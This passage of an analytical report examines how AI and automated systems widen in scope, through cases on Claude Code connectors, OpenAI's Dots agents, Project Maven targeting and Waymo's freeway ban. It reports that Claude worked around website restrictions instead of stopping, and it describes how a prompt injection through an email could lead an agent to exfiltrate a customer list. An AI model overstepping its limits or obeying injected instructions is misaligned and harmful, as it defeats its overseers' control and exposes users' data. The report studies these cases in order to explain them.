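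Claude Code therefore had no training restriction, and describing a product as a coding tool doesn't forbid other uses. Its history is poor evidence that a serious domain restriction failed, because it hardly had one. The history does show that a product's name is a bad guide to its scope. An inspector who classed Claude Code as a narrow system in February 2025 because Anthropic offered it to programmers would have been wrong from the first day. Anthropic still uses the phrase "agentic coding system" on the product's web page, *Claude Code*.

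### Adding mail, calendars and databases

The command line gave the agent access to the user's own computer, but much office work happens elsewhere, in mailboxes, shared calendars and company databases. Developers use connectors to reach these. A connector is a program that lets an AI system use certain functions of another service, such as searching a mailbox or adding a calendar entry. In November 2024, Anthropic published a standard for connectors, the Model Context Protocol, so that one connector could work with many AI products. On 26 June 2025, it announced that users of its desktop app could install connectors with one click.

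Suppose a small firm uses a coding agent to repair its billing software. The fault affects only some customers, so an engineer connects the agent to the customer database. Customers have described the problem in emails, so the engineer connects the support mailbox, and then the staff calendar, so that the agent can schedule the repair for a quiet evening. Each connection helps with a programming job, but together they also let the agent read complaints, look up what each customer pays and see who is on holiday. The firm now has most of what it needs to automate complaint handling, and somebody will probably suggest doing so.

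A combination of connectors can be riskier than any single one. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. If the firm's agent could only read mail, a malicious email might make it write a misleading summary. Many mail connectors can also send messages. If the agent had one of these and access to the database, the same email might make it send the customer list to the attacker. An owner who approves connectors one at a time may never consider that combination.

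Cowork could use a customer's existing connectors from launch, and could also work on websites through a browser extension. In the announcement, Anthropic warned users about prompt injection and said that securing agents' actions was "still an active area of development".

### How much of the work is still programming

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the best figures on this widening, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. A language model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work. These shares of sessions changed the most.

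| Type of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Deploying, configuring and running software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

Anthropic checked the model's labels against automatic records of each session. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code had added or deleted lines. This supports the coding labels but is weaker evidence for the others. Some of the data analysis may also have served software projects. If so, the last row overstates the move away from programming.

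The study could also understate the shift from coding to general work. Each session received only one label, so a debugging session that included a tax question would count as debugging. The study left out automated runs, and probably also the office work that people did in Cowork after January.

The range of users grew along with the range of tasks. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups were managers, salespeople and lawyers. Some were still programming, like a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts. Among sessions that changed code, 29% of those by people in other occupations met Anthropic's strictest test of success, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. The tool let people program who couldn't before, which widens a system's reach even if every session stays within the original domain.

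Programming still accounted for about four fifths of Claude Code sessions in April 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* had also found that programming dominated, based on an earlier Anthropic study. But a safety case based on the software domain would have to cover the remaining fifth. Over the whole seven months, 13% of sessions produced analysis or prose, or about 52,000 sessions in the sample alone.

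### Agents sold for everything

By late 2026 OpenAI was selling a general agent directly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reports that the company announced Dots at its developer conference on 29 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, and each had its own cloud computer. They worked with the office messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams from the start, and Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, adds that OpenAI planned to make them available by text message.

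Running the agent on a separate computer somewhat protects the user's own files, but much of that protection disappears when the user connects personal accounts. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events among the data that Dots and Meta's rival agent can access. Depending on what the user has connected, Dots can also send email and make purchases without being asked.

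On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20. High costs had limited the number of users until OpenAI made Dots cheaper to run. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots had needed a lot of computing power, so OpenAI began sending many tasks to cheaper models. One of its newer models cost about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

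The models behind Dots had therefore changed within about two months of the launch. A user who trusted GPT-6 Astra with a mailbox in September might have had a different model reading the mail by December. OpenAI now also measures its agents on errands such as booking classes and ordering groceries, so its engineers have a score to improve on tasks that coding agents weren't meant to do.

### Whether permissions can keep the job narrow

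Some people would reply that the model's breadth doesn't matter much if its permissions are narrow. A company could give a bookkeeping agent its own account, with the right to read invoices and draft payments but not to approve them. Even if the agent knew a great deal about medicine and persuasion, the bank's software would reject an attempt to send money. Unlike a system prompt, this limit doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

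Anthropic provides several such limits. Cowork can't read or edit a folder unless the user has given it access, and it asks before taking significant actions. It runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates its work from the rest of the system. After one user accidentally removed files, Anthropic added protection against deletion, so restrictions can also tighten with experience. In October 2025, the company gave Claude Code a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files and network addresses that commands can reach.

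Approval steps are weaker because they depend on a person's attention. Claude Code's default settings originally made users approve each action. A typical session in Anthropic's usage study had about four requests from the user, each setting off around ten actions, so a user who approved each action individually would have given about 40 approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users rejected only 3% of permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Users apparently do read plans, but many probably approve individual commands without much thought, although the low rejection rate could also mean that nearly all the requests were reasonable.

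Many users also loosened the settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules allowed any command. Many more allowed a program such as Python to run with any input. Users may think such a rule permits only Python, but it is nearly as permissive as allowing any command, because the agent can write a Python program that deletes files or sends data.

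Anthropic also found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. But the 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, and bypassing the checks may be sensible inside a sandbox or on a spare computer with nothing valuable on it.

Users also tend to loosen permissions as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Anthropic's study, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, followed people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic interpreted the gradual rise as growing trust, but noted that some users may just have been changing the default settings to suit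 their preferences. People who found the agent unreliable may also have quit well before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

Anthropic later made auto mode the default on most of its plans. In this mode, a classifier, rather than the user, checks many of the agent's actions. The user's rules still apply first, except for very broad ones, so a rule permitting all Python programs should no longer bypass the check. Using a classifier could well be safer than asking a tired person to approve 40 actions, but the restriction then depends on another AI system, whose mistakes the user may not notice.

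The figures show that a safety case can't assume an agent's permissions at launch will still be in force a year later. But they come from people who mostly control their own settings. A bank's security department would presumably be slower to widen an agent's permissions than a programmer working alone, so the figures don't show that firm permissions are impossible to maintain.

Some limits also fail without anyone loosening them. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. It described the real-world impact as minimal and considered the behaviour significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported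 in July and September.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This is much stronger than restricting particular sites, because an agent that can get around a blocked page can't do so without a connection. It also makes the tests less like real use. A company can accept that for its own evaluations, but OpenAI couldn't disconnect Dots from the internet without removing most of what its subscribers pay for.

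## Project Maven from drone video to targeting

Project Maven, a US military AI programme, spread through a series of official decisions, whereas Claude Code spread to office work largely because its users took it there. In 2017 Maven was a plan for software to label objects in drone footage. By 2026 the Maven Smart System, as the military now calls it, was recommending targets and weapons to commanders during a war.

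### What the 2017 memorandum ordered

The programme's founding document is the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), a two-page memorandum by Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. Work first assigned the team to help analysts with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The software would detect and classify objects and alert analysts to them. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that drones were sending back more video than analysts could handle. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, said in Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) that adding 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible.

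Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, described the plan in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* (2017). The software would begin with 38 classes of objects. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

The planned system was narrow in the same four ways as the supermarket's first forecaster. Its training covered 38 classes of objects, its input was drone video, its output was labels and alerts, and its purpose was the campaign against ISIS. But Work didn't present any of these limits as permanent. He wrote in the memorandum that more advanced computer vision would follow, and that the team would extend similar technology to "other defense intelligence mission areas" after successful early work, which was the only condition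 he set for the extension.

### How the system grew

| Date | Who decided | What they added | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work | Object detection in drone video | Too much video for the analysts |
| 2018 | Google | Nothing (Google chose to leave) | Employees' objections |
| 2018 to 2026 | The Pentagon and Palantir | Radar, satellite and communications data, then strike planning | One program in place of eight or nine |
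| May 2024 | The Pentagon | Thousands of users at five commands | Wider access to the tools |
| Late 2024 | Palantir and Anthropic | A language model, Claude | Better targeting options |
| March 2025 | NATO | The alliance's command staff | Faster decisions |
| October 2026 | The US Marine Corps | Every Marine command, on more networks | Growing demand |
| November 2026 | Poland | The Polish armed forces | Support for battlefield decisions |

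Google supplied image-recognition software early in the project and described the intended uses as non-offensive. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking it to leave the project. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. These commitments restricted only Google, because the Pentagon could turn to other contractors, including Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

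In February 2024, Schuyler Moore said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets for American air strikes in Iraq. Moore was chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and had carried out the strikes. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, describes this as the first public statement that the system had contributed to individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. Cukor's forecast had arguably held for seven years, because finding a possible threat is different from deciding to attack it, but Maven's work was moving closer to that decision.

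Maven had expanded further by March 2026, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that Maven combined radar signals, images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested the direction of attack and the munitions. A commander could identify a target and act on it in one program.

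None of this required a broader image-recognition model. A detector trained to find trucks still only finds trucks when Palantir connects it to a radar feed and a planning tool. Drexler warned in 2015 that specialized systems connected in the wrong way could form a system with far wider abilities than any of them, and Maven is a good example of how that can happen.

Adding Claude was a different kind of step because Claude is a general-purpose model. Accounts of its role differ. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that language models in the system scan and summarise documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. Klare writes that the combined system can list targets, rank them by importance, and draw up new lists after reading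 damage reports. These accounts may be compatible, since Klare describes the whole platform and the other two describe Claude's part in it.

The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work. Klare attributes this to the company's refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and reports that the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. In *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, Akram-Boshar (2026) reports that the government has acknowledged using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, to enable strikes on Iran. As with Google, the supplier's restrictions limited the Pentagon only until it found another supplier. Anthropic's conditions also wouldn't have kept Maven out of targeting, because a system that recommends targets to a human officer is not an autonomous weapon.

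The number of Maven users rose quickly. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract in 2024 allowed for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field. A year later, the agency then running Maven said it had more than 20,000 users. In March 2026, the Pentagon planned to make Maven a programme of record, which would bring long-term funding, according to iGuRu.gr's *Maven Smart System στο οπλοστάσιο των ΗΠΑ* (2026).

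*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) shows the same growth within one service. In August 2025 the Marine Corps gave dozens of units access, but only through a secret network. By the following summer, about 5,500 Marines were using the system in a month. Since October 2026, every command has been able to open accounts on any network it is authorised to use. Marines also now file situation reports through a Maven application instead of manually, a kind of office work not mentioned in the 2017 memorandum.

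Poland's contract gives its military five years of access to Maven for about $300 million. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) reports that the system will generate possible courses of action for commanders, so Poland is starting with abilities that the US version took years to acquire.

### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using Maven to help. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

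These figures don't show how long anyone spent checking each target. Albergotti explains that Central Command keeps lists of fixed targets, which analysts have compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. Reviewers normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. A thousand strikes in a day may therefore reflect years of preparation. But speed matters more once the prepared targets run out, or when a system proposes new ones within minutes of processing a damage report. O'Connor writes that by July, Central Command's chief had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted.

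On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) puts it at 175 or more, and Iranian state media put it at 182. An initial US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission later concluded that the strike may have been a war crime (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*).

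### Competing explanations for the school strike

By nearly all accounts, US intelligence about the site was out of date. The school had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting records still listed it as a military site. The main disagreement is about whether AI contributed to the mistake.

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts, who they said had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information that a school was there. The New York Times also quoted officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Armies can make this kind of mistake without AI. When US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials blamed outdated maps and databases.

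Later reports attributed a larger role to AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The officials listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, so Erfan's headline, which blames only AI, goes further than the findings. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and that its targeting databases had technical flaws.

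How the school got onto the target list is unresolved. Albergotti thinks it probably came from the old list that people had compiled. Klare cites a preliminary assessment by Central Command that the site was on an AI-generated list and that human supervision had been inadequate. If Albergotti is right, the AI may only have helped the military act faster on an old mistake. The Central Command assessment would mean that the system turned an outdated record into a recommendation, which people accepted too readily.

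Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, since people can trust software too much when it works as intended. O'Connor's sources say the AI systems in the war largely did what their programmers meant them to do.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). A company that can't find out how a customer used its model can hardly enforce a restriction on that use.

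The Pentagon's own findings might settle some of this. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the delay to failures going back years. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still not published them in early December.

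### Scope creep or a planned programme

Much of Maven's growth, including the addition of satellite images and radar, fit the original plan. Work wanted to turn the Pentagon's data into useful intelligence quickly and to improve military decisions, and he said from the start that drone video was only the first task. Officials also made the main additions deliberately, through contracts and announcements, whereas legal scholars usually reserve the term "function creep" for changes that happen almost unnoticed.

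The move from intelligence into operations is harder to find in the 2017 documents. Work's memorandum covers tools for interpreting what sensors record and places the team under the Pentagon's intelligence office. It doesn't mention matching targets with weapons or planning attacks. Cukor said in 2017 that the software would help weapon systems detect objects, so a connection with weapons was public. But someone who heard him say that AI would not soon select targets would probably not have expected a system that ranks them.

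Maven seems best described as a planned programme whose later stages outgrew the plan. The change looked more gradual from inside the Pentagon than from outside, because the public learned of the system's role in strikes only when officials chose to disclose it. A planned expansion is safer in one way, because somebody has to approve each addition and can demand new safeguards first.

### Safeguards that grew and safeguards that didn't

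Some controls expanded with the system. The Marine Corps requires each user to have an account, limits users to networks they are authorised to use, and provides training materials. It encourages every command to appoint someone to oversee the system's introduction. These measures control who can use Maven but do little to ensure that its recommendations are right.

People still had to approve strikes, but the value of their approval depends on how much time they have to review each target. Suppose twenty officers each spend eight hours a day reviewing targets. With 100 targets a day, they have 96 minutes for each one. With 1,000, they have less than ten. The approval rule is the same in both cases, but an officer with ten minutes is much less likely to compare old and new satellite images. Keeping the reviews equally thorough would take ten times as many officers, or better tools for checking.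 Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House whom Klare quotes, worries that approval could become a formality. That worry seems reasonable given the Claude Code users who accepted nearly every permission request, although approving a missile strike is a graver decision than approving a file edit.

Protection for civilians apparently weakened as the system spread. Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation mentions deep cuts to the Pentagon office responsible for that protection. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so developers don't supply them. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, which would leave a military unable to tell whether its tools were improving.

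The software's accuracy is another reason for careful review. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Palantir may have improved the software since, and the figures have little bearing on Minab, where the main problem was an old record of a fixed site. But they suggest the military widened the system's uses well before it could do its original task, identifying objects, as well as the analysts it was meant to help.

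The quality of the underlying data didn't keep up either. A faster system makes an outdated database entry more dangerous, because fewer people are likely to look at it before someone acts on it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automated check against public services such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. This check would add another input to Maven, but it could have revealed the school.

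## Self-driving cars and their permitted operating conditions

Unlike the Pentagon, which could extend Maven to new tasks without asking an outside regulator, a company that runs driverless taxis in California has to state in advance where and when its cars may drive themselves, and it needs the state's approval to expand those conditions. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, has repeatedly obtained that approval. Its service has spread from a few suburbs to more than a dozen metropolitan areas, but in November 2026 California withdrew part of Waymo's permission.

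### What the permit describes

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a self-driving system is designed to work. An earlier legal definition, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, lists geographic area, type of road, range of speeds, and conditions such as weather and time of day.

The permits that California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced for two taxi companies show how specific a domain can be (California DMV, 2021). Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, could operate in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, in light rain and light fog. Waymo could operate in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, in rain and light fog. If light rain had turned into a storm during a trip, a Cruise car would have been outside its domain even on streets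 where it was allowed to operate.

A company therefore has to plan for conditions that change during a trip. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to certify that its cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the domain, and to explain what a car will do if it ends up outside, such as pulling out of traffic and stopping. The domain is thus an action restriction built into the car, and the permit adds a use restriction on the company.

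### From the Phoenix suburbs to freeways

Waymo began testing around Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017, and in 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs near Chandler. Arizona relied largely on companies' own statements that their cars met the state's conditions, so Waymo mostly decided for itself when to expand.

California required more steps. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reports that Waymo received the state's first permit to test without a safety driver. The permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways by day and night. A 2021 permit then let Waymo charge for its service. Carrying paying passengers requires approval from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission.

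The commission approved freeway driving in March 2024, but Waymo didn't offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, the company first tested its cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, collecting examples of system failures, crashes, and transitions between freeways and ordinary streets. It also agreed on procedures with the California Highway Patrol. For about twenty months, Waymo's caution kept its public service within narrower limits than the commission had set.

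Later that November the DMV approved a much larger area. Until then, Waymo had been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The new domain included San Diego and Sacramento, and the approval also covered a new vehicle called the Ojai. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* shows that the company then had to ask the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

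California tightened the process in April 2026. A company now needs an approved amendment before its cars can use a new type of road, enter a new area, run at different hours, or drive more than 15 miles per hour faster than before. It also needs an amendment to add a vehicle model or remove a listed restriction, such as one on bad weather. For ordinary cars, the company must submit an updated safety case and complete at least 25,000 test miles across the intended domain, compared with 50,000 for a first permit.

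### The freeway ban

On 18 May 2026, months after Waymo began offering freeway rides, its cars drove into active construction zones in California. The company paused freeway rides in all four areas where it then offered them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In either case, the car might enter the zone and keep driving at speed.

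The recall covered 3,871 of Waymo's driving systems. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts it as the company's sixth. Earlier recalls involved flooded roads, stopped school buses, towed vehicles, and low-speed collisions with gates, chains and utility poles. A car can encounter all of these on a road it is approved to use, so approving the road didn't settle whether the software could handle everything on it.

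Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in late July, starting in Phoenix. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

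The DMV banned Waymo from driverless operation on all California freeways on 11 November and made the order public six days later. In a statement quoted in *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), it said the "recurring incursions" into construction zones posed an imminent hazard. State rules define such a hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while officials investigate. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

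Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, although California had no authority there. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. City service continued, with more than half a million trips a week. Waymo said the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes largely isolated. The DMV's word "recurring" seems more accurate, because Waymo's recall report in June had described more than a dozen incursions.

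### What the crash figures cover

Waymo's overall safety record is still very good. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The rates below are injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
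| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than human drivers' does. This is some evidence that the company could add cities without making its cars much more dangerous, though streets differ from city to city and Waymo chose which cities to enter first.

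The comparison counts every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault. Waymo's crash counts come from federally required reports, while the human figures come from police records. Police never hear about some crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

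Waymo has a stake in the result, but it uses public crash reports so that other researchers can check it. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, summarised in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's reported 95% reduction in serious injuries is less certain because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes.

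All of this is consistent with the freeway ban. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers there. The figure also covers only crashes with injuries, so it doesn't count three cars that drive past construction workers without touching anyone, even if the workers were in serious danger.

A short road test can prove little about safety. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one about every 265,000 miles, so a car no safer than a human driver would probably complete the 25,000 miles required for an amendment without an injury crash. The test can reveal frequent faults, but most of the argument for a wider domain has to come from the safety case and from experience elsewhere.

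### General knowledge for rare events

Waymo's software was also changing as the permitted conditions widened. Driving software traditionally has separate parts for perception, which finds and identifies objects, and planning, which chooses a path. In 2024 Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental model built on Google's Gemini that did both. EMMA took in camera images, a route instruction and the car's recent movements, and output the car's next positions as text. Training it to detect objects, map the road and plan a path together improved its performance on all three tasks.

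EMMA was not ready to replace the existing software. It could process only a few images at a time, needed a lot of computing power, and couldn't use lidar or radar, which measure distance with laser light and radio waves.

In December 2025 Waymo described a broader system, the Waymo Foundation Model. One part quickly combines data from all the sensors. Another, which Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo gave the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead, where a sensible driver would take another route even if the lane beside it was clear. Waymo uses large versions of the model to train smaller ones that run in the cars, and separate software checks each proposed path.

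The "world model" that Waymo announced in February 2026 is a simulator that generates artificial camera and lidar data. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very wide range of videos. Waymo can use the simulator to test how its software would respond to a tornado or an elephant in the road.

This happens because rare events are hard to learn from driving records. Even a fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles may never have encountered an elephant, whereas a general-purpose model has probably learned what one looks like and how it moves. Almost anything can end up on a road, so developers of self-driving cars face the same pressure that leads forecasters to add sources.

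Michaud and colleagues remark that self-driving cars work without broad training on text. Waymo's cars support the point that such training isn't necessary, since they were carrying passengers without a driver four years before the EMMA paper. Broad training may still be useful, because a company that already drives well in ordinary conditions may gain most from improving its response to rare ones, where Waymo expects general knowledge to help. The published crash rates don't separate cars by software version, so they can't show how much it has helped so far.

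General knowledge also wouldn't fix every fault. It might help a car recognise an unfamiliar arrangement of cones and signs as a construction zone, but it would help less with the other problem in the recall, where a car recognised the zone but gave more weight to avoiding something else.

Waymo has therefore loosened the restriction on its software's training but kept the restriction on its actions. The model may have learned about elephants and house fires, but its task is still to choose a path for one car. Drexler's translator also needs broad knowledge for a narrow task, though a car's path has far fewer other uses than a translator's text.

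California's rules reflect the same division. Changes to roads, speeds, hours and vehicles are on the list of those that need an amendment, but replacing the driving model is not. The safety case has to address "artificial intelligence safety", so the DMV might examine a new model when the company next applies to expand. But if a safety argument depended on the software having no information about people, a company could undermine it by replacing the model, without changing any condition on the list.

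### Why California could enforce the limit

Freeways are in fixed places on a map. Waymo's software tracks the car's location and can leave freeways out of its routes, so following a ban on freeways requires no difficult judgement. A chatbot restricted to one topic must interpret every request, and people can disguise their requests.

A construction closure is a harder boundary to enforce because it can appear overnight, and the car has to recognise it using the same software whose mistakes the boundary is meant to prevent. The DMV's order replaced this unreliable limit with a cruder one that is enforceable with a map but also excludes many miles of freeway with no construction.

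The 2026 rules apply a similar idea to emergencies. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that local officials can mark off an area electronically and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This might also work for construction if road agencies reported every closure promptly and accurately.

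Breaches are also easy to see. Construction workers notice a taxi driving through their site, and another driver filmed the Waymo on Interstate 280. The DMV issued its order six days after the Burlingame incident. By contrast, the public learned about Maven's part in air strikes only when officials disclosed it, and usually no one sees a coding agent open the wrong folder.

The DMV could act quickly because its rules allow an immediate restriction when it finds an imminent hazard. A company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The company then has to show that it has fixed the problem. Waymo had good reason to take the restriction seriously, because the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian and the department accused the company of withholding information.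 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business the following year.

These powers didn't prevent the breaches. Waymo's cars entered a closure in November despite earlier restrictions, a recall and a software update. Luck was part of the reason nobody was hurt. Correcting a system after it crosses a boundary is reasonable when most breaches do little or no damage, but it would be a poor way to control a system whose first breach could cause a catastrophe.

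Finally, Waymo could comply immediately because it owns every car affected by the June recall and manages its fleet centrally. It could stop freeway trips without persuading thousands of owners to install an update. This is harder with privately owned cars, so California's rules require the manufacturer to keep the self-driving system off public roads until the owner has installed any available safety update. The developer of an open-weight language model has no comparable control over downloaded copies. Complying also cost Waymo relatively little, because the DMV removed only one type of road and left the company with most of its business.

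## Laws that tie a system to a stated purpose

California's permits limit where and when a driverless car may operate, while other laws limit what people may use a system for. The software can usually do the forbidden job as easily as the permitted one, so a purpose limit lasts only while people obey it and legislators don't change it. Government databases have the longest record of such limits, and the European Union's AI Act includes a similar idea.

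### Function creep and planned expansion

Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore contestable, change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. The proper activity is the job people set the system up to do. A change is transformative if the system ends up doing a different kind of job, and imperceptible if each step looks like a small extension of the existing job.

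A library that extends its lending database to three new branches is still using it to manage loans. If it then starts sending the police a weekly list of people who borrowed books on explosives, the database has become a surveillance tool, though the librarians may think they have only added a report.

Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation by whether people acknowledge the change. With function creep, nobody admits that the system now does something different, so people never have the discussion the change calls for. A planned expansion may be just as large, but somebody proposes it openly and others can object. A change that officials planned can still surprise outsiders, as with Maven.

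### Eurodac

Under the EU's Dublin rules, one country is responsible for examining each asylum claim, often the country where the person first entered. Eurodac, a shared fingerprint database, helps officials apply those rules. If someone claims asylum in Germany and the database matches their fingerprints to a set taken in Italy three months earlier, Germany can ask Italy to take over the claim. The regulation that created Eurodac in 2000 limited the database's purpose to helping apply the Dublin Convention, but two later regulations widened that purpose.

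| Regulation | In use from | Main purposes | Main data | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | January 2003 | Finding the country responsible for an asylum claim | Fingerprints | 14 |
| 2013 | July 2015 | The same, plus police searches on terrorism and serious crime | Fingerprints | 14 |
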